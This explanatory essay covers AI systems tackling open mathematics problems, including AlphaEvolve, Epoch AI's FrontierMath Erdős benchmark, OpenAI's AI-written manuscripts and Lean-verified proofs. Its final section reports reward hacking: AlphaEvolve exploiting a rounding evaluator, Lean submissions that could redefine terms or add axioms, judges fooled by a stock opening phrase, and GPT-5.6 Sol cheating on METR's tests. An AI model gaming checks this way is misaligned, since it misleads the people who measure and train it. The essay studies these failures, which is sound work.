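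DeepMind's first report covered more than 50 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. It reduced the side of the outer hexagon by 0.3%, from 3.943 to 3.931. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. The later study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, co-written by the mathematician Terence Tao, covers 67 problems. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. A match is hard to interpret, because the known result may already be the best possible.

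The loop can work without Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. It still relies on the people who set it up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes experts who worked for many months to find the hidden constraints and the scoring that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Much of the difficulty had moved from solving the problem to writing a score that leads towards a solution.

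### Questions that no single example can settle

A set of whole numbers has *distinct sums* if no two different selections from it add up to the same total. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both have this property. A natural score for a set of n numbers is its largest number divided by 2ⁿ, and lower is better. The first set scores 8/16, or 0.5, and the second 7/16, or about 0.44. Before 2026, the lowest score mathematicians had reached with large sets was about 0.22.

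A search like AlphaEvolve's could try to lower that record. But the mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1931 whether the ratio has a floor above zero, and no single set can settle that. With a record of 0.1, the floor could still be 0.05. Most open problems likewise require a proof of a general statement, not an object that a program can measure.

Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, makes such questions checkable too. It checks each step of a proof and accepts the proof only if every step follows. The score is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 otherwise. Lean can also confirm a lemma along the way, but that doesn't show whether the lemma will be useful.

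*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test that the research organisation Epoch AI used Lean to build from problems Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. He picked the ones he considered most difficult and interesting, and included only those whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture without human help. It gets one attempt, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time.

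GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, and it eventually solved five:

| Conjecture | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ratio for sets with distinct sums has a floor above zero | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| A graph can need infinitely many colours even if its finite parts nearly need only two | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
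| The sums of pairs from n numbers always involve many different primes | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| A graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Every fraction from 1 up to 2 is the growth exponent for some two-part graph | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Only the second and third count towards the benchmark score. Astra also disproved the first conjecture during the official run, but doing so cost $405, which was over the limit. Epoch AI didn't yet know Astra's prices and had metered it at about half the real rate, so the failed attempts had actually cost $545 to $572 each.

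All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The official run cost about $10,000 per solution. Most of the extra money went on 56 other conjectures, which Astra attempted 172 times without solving any. A few failures on a single conjecture are weak evidence, because even with a one in three chance of success, Astra would fail three times in a row 30% of the time. But 172 failures make it very unlikely that Astra had that high a chance on many of the 56.

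Requiring Lean also makes the task harder, because converting an argument into Lean can be a large project, even though the resulting proof is easy to check. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May 2026, the written argument took 18 pages. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite.

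### OpenAI's manuscripts and the Riemann hypothesis

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions from anyone, with or without AI. Many came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, OpenAI published answers to about 9% of them. This is only a rough guide to the model's success rate because OpenAI left out results it considered less significant.

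About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People have to check the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error in one that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 are a minimum, since few people had had time to read the other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs without a Lean version would contain errors, possibly serious.

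A Lean proof guarantees only the statement written in Lean. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

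On 26 October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis about SAT, which bears on the P versus NP objection, and released the model's output for experts to study. If the disproof is right, the randomised version of the hypothesis is also false, and the strongest lower bounds that Kane, Karimi, Foster and their colleagues proved for reinforcement learning rest on a false assumption. The disproof would not show that P equals NP, because an algorithm can be faster than every exponential and still slower than every polynomial. Results that assume only P ≠ NP or NP ≠ RP would be unaffected.

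In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had developed the proof with Claude, and the Lean version has about 17 million lines. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later, after running several independent proof checkers, the organisation that develops Lean and the group behind its mathematical library certified both the proof and the formal statement of the hypothesis. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard saying that no human yet fully understands the proof.

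The proof took over 160 years to find and one day to check, which makes it one of the clearest examples of the gap between checking and finding. Claude did not find it alone, since Alpöge chose the general approach before Claude made the technical advances.

### What would count against Wei's prediction

Wei's 2025 prediction for the next few years covers only solvable problems with all five of his properties. The conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős lack the fifth, because Lean can't rank one failed proof above another, so the solutions found so far go beyond his prediction. Only the broader wording of his verifier's law, which requires just that a problem be possible to solve and easy to verify, covers these conjectures.

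The unsolved conjectures are weak evidence against the broader wording, partly because only a few months have passed and partly because there may be no proof to find. Adamczewski and Bloom reduce this second risk by accepting a proof of either the conjecture or its negation. But for some conjectures neither proof may exist, and others may have only proofs far too long to write down. For example, the smallest number of colours that can cover the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the 68 conjectures include one for each number. Exactly one of the three is true, unless the axioms of mathematics leave the question open, but it may not have a proof of reasonable length.

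Problems that ask for an object are more likely to be unsolvable. A program can confirm that a proposed object works, but if no such object exists, the search can go on forever. Epoch AI has another set of 50 unsolved problems of this kind, and estimates that 10–40% of them have no solution. One usable test is whether more than 20 remain unsolved at the end of 2029, after serious and well-funded attempts. At most 20 should be unsolvable, so some of those remaining would have to be solvable. The test depends on the estimate being right and on the verifiers accepting every correct answer. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers might miss correct solutions.

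Another way is to use problems whose solutions are known to exist. Astra's disproof of the floor conjecture means that for any positive number, such as 0.1, some set with distinct sums has a ratio below it. But the proof doesn't indicate how large such a set must be. Checking a set of 100 numbers directly would require comparing about 10³⁰ totals, so a candidate might be impractical to verify unless it came with its own proof.

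Puzzles with hidden solutions avoid this problem. Someone could choose the positions of 10,000 switches in the lamp game, then write only clauses that those positions satisfy. A solution certainly exists, and checking any guess takes a fraction of a second and gives an exact score. If AI systems failed on well-chosen puzzles of this kind for years, it would count against Wei's prediction, as the difficulty of inverting secure hash functions already seems to. He could reply, as with hashes, that the score is misleading, but he would have to name such exceptions in advance to keep his prediction testable.

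The record of failures matters as much as the list of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not." If a company tries 4,000 problems and publishes only its best results, it can only add to the evidence for Wei's claim. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

### When a search exploits its verifier

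A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates will also keep any candidate that scores too high by mistake. Suppose one program in 10,000 triggers a bug in the evaluator and gets a perfect score. A search that tries 100,000 programs will almost certainly find the bug, and later rounds will build on the program that triggered it.

Tao described a case from the AlphaEvolve work on his blog in November 2025. He and his colleagues had asked for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Their evaluator treated two distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places. AlphaEvolve scored well without solving the problem by putting many of the corners at almost the same point, so that the evaluator could not tell the distances apart. One of the 68 Erdős conjectures is that no convex polygon has this property. If it is true, a convex polygon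 can get a perfect score only through an error in the evaluator. Exact arithmetic prevents this error, but somebody has to anticipate it.

Proofs in Lean need similar protection. A submission could redefine a term in the conjecture so that the statement becomes trivial, add the conclusion as an axiom, or turn off part of the checking. Epoch AI therefore uses a separate program that compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy and rechecks the whole proof from scratch. The program can't prevent a poor translation of the original question into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an earlier project in which an AI system disproved an Erdős conjecture under one meaning of "density" and proved it under another. A third version remains open.

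Verifiers sometimes reject correct answers and accept wrong ones, even in mathematics exercises with known answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a rule-based checker that rejects 12/36 when the answer key says 1/3, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They also cite tests in which language models used as judges accepted 35–66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a promise to solve the problem step by step.

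They model the verifier as a noisy channel. It accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and rejects a right one with probability ρ₁. If R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)R + ρ₀

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.3, right answers get an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.1. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.6, so the learner still moves in the right direction but gets a weaker signal. If the two error rates added up to more than 1, wrong answers would get a higher reward on average than right ones.

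A simple correction subtracts ρ₀ from each reward and divides the result by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. In the example, an accepted answer then receives 1.5 and a rejected one about −0.17. The average reward is again exactly 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. GRPO cancels this correction completely because it scales rewards within each group, so Cai and colleagues apply the correction at a later step. They also propose a correction that uses only ρ₁, which a trainer can estimate by sending some of the rejected answers to a second judge. Both corrections improved training on mathematics problems and came close to the results with a perfect verifier.

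The corrections assume that errors don't depend on the answer's content. A policy that finds a loophole breaks this assumption. If a model solves 20% of its problems and an opening phrase gets 60% of its wrong answers accepted, using the phrase every time raises its average reward from 0.2 to 0.68 without solving any more problems. Cai and colleagues tested some errors that depended on content and found that the corrections still helped, but they acknowledge that the formulas don't remove all the bias in such cases.

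Loopholes also make it hard to measure what a trained model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if it breaks the rules or uses a loophole. By that rule, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting these attempts as successes raised it to over 270 hours. R&D World reports that leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

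METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It detected cheating by this model more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. Any cheating it failed to detect would count as success, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. A training run that used such tasks without checking for cheating would reward successful cheating as much as an honest solution.
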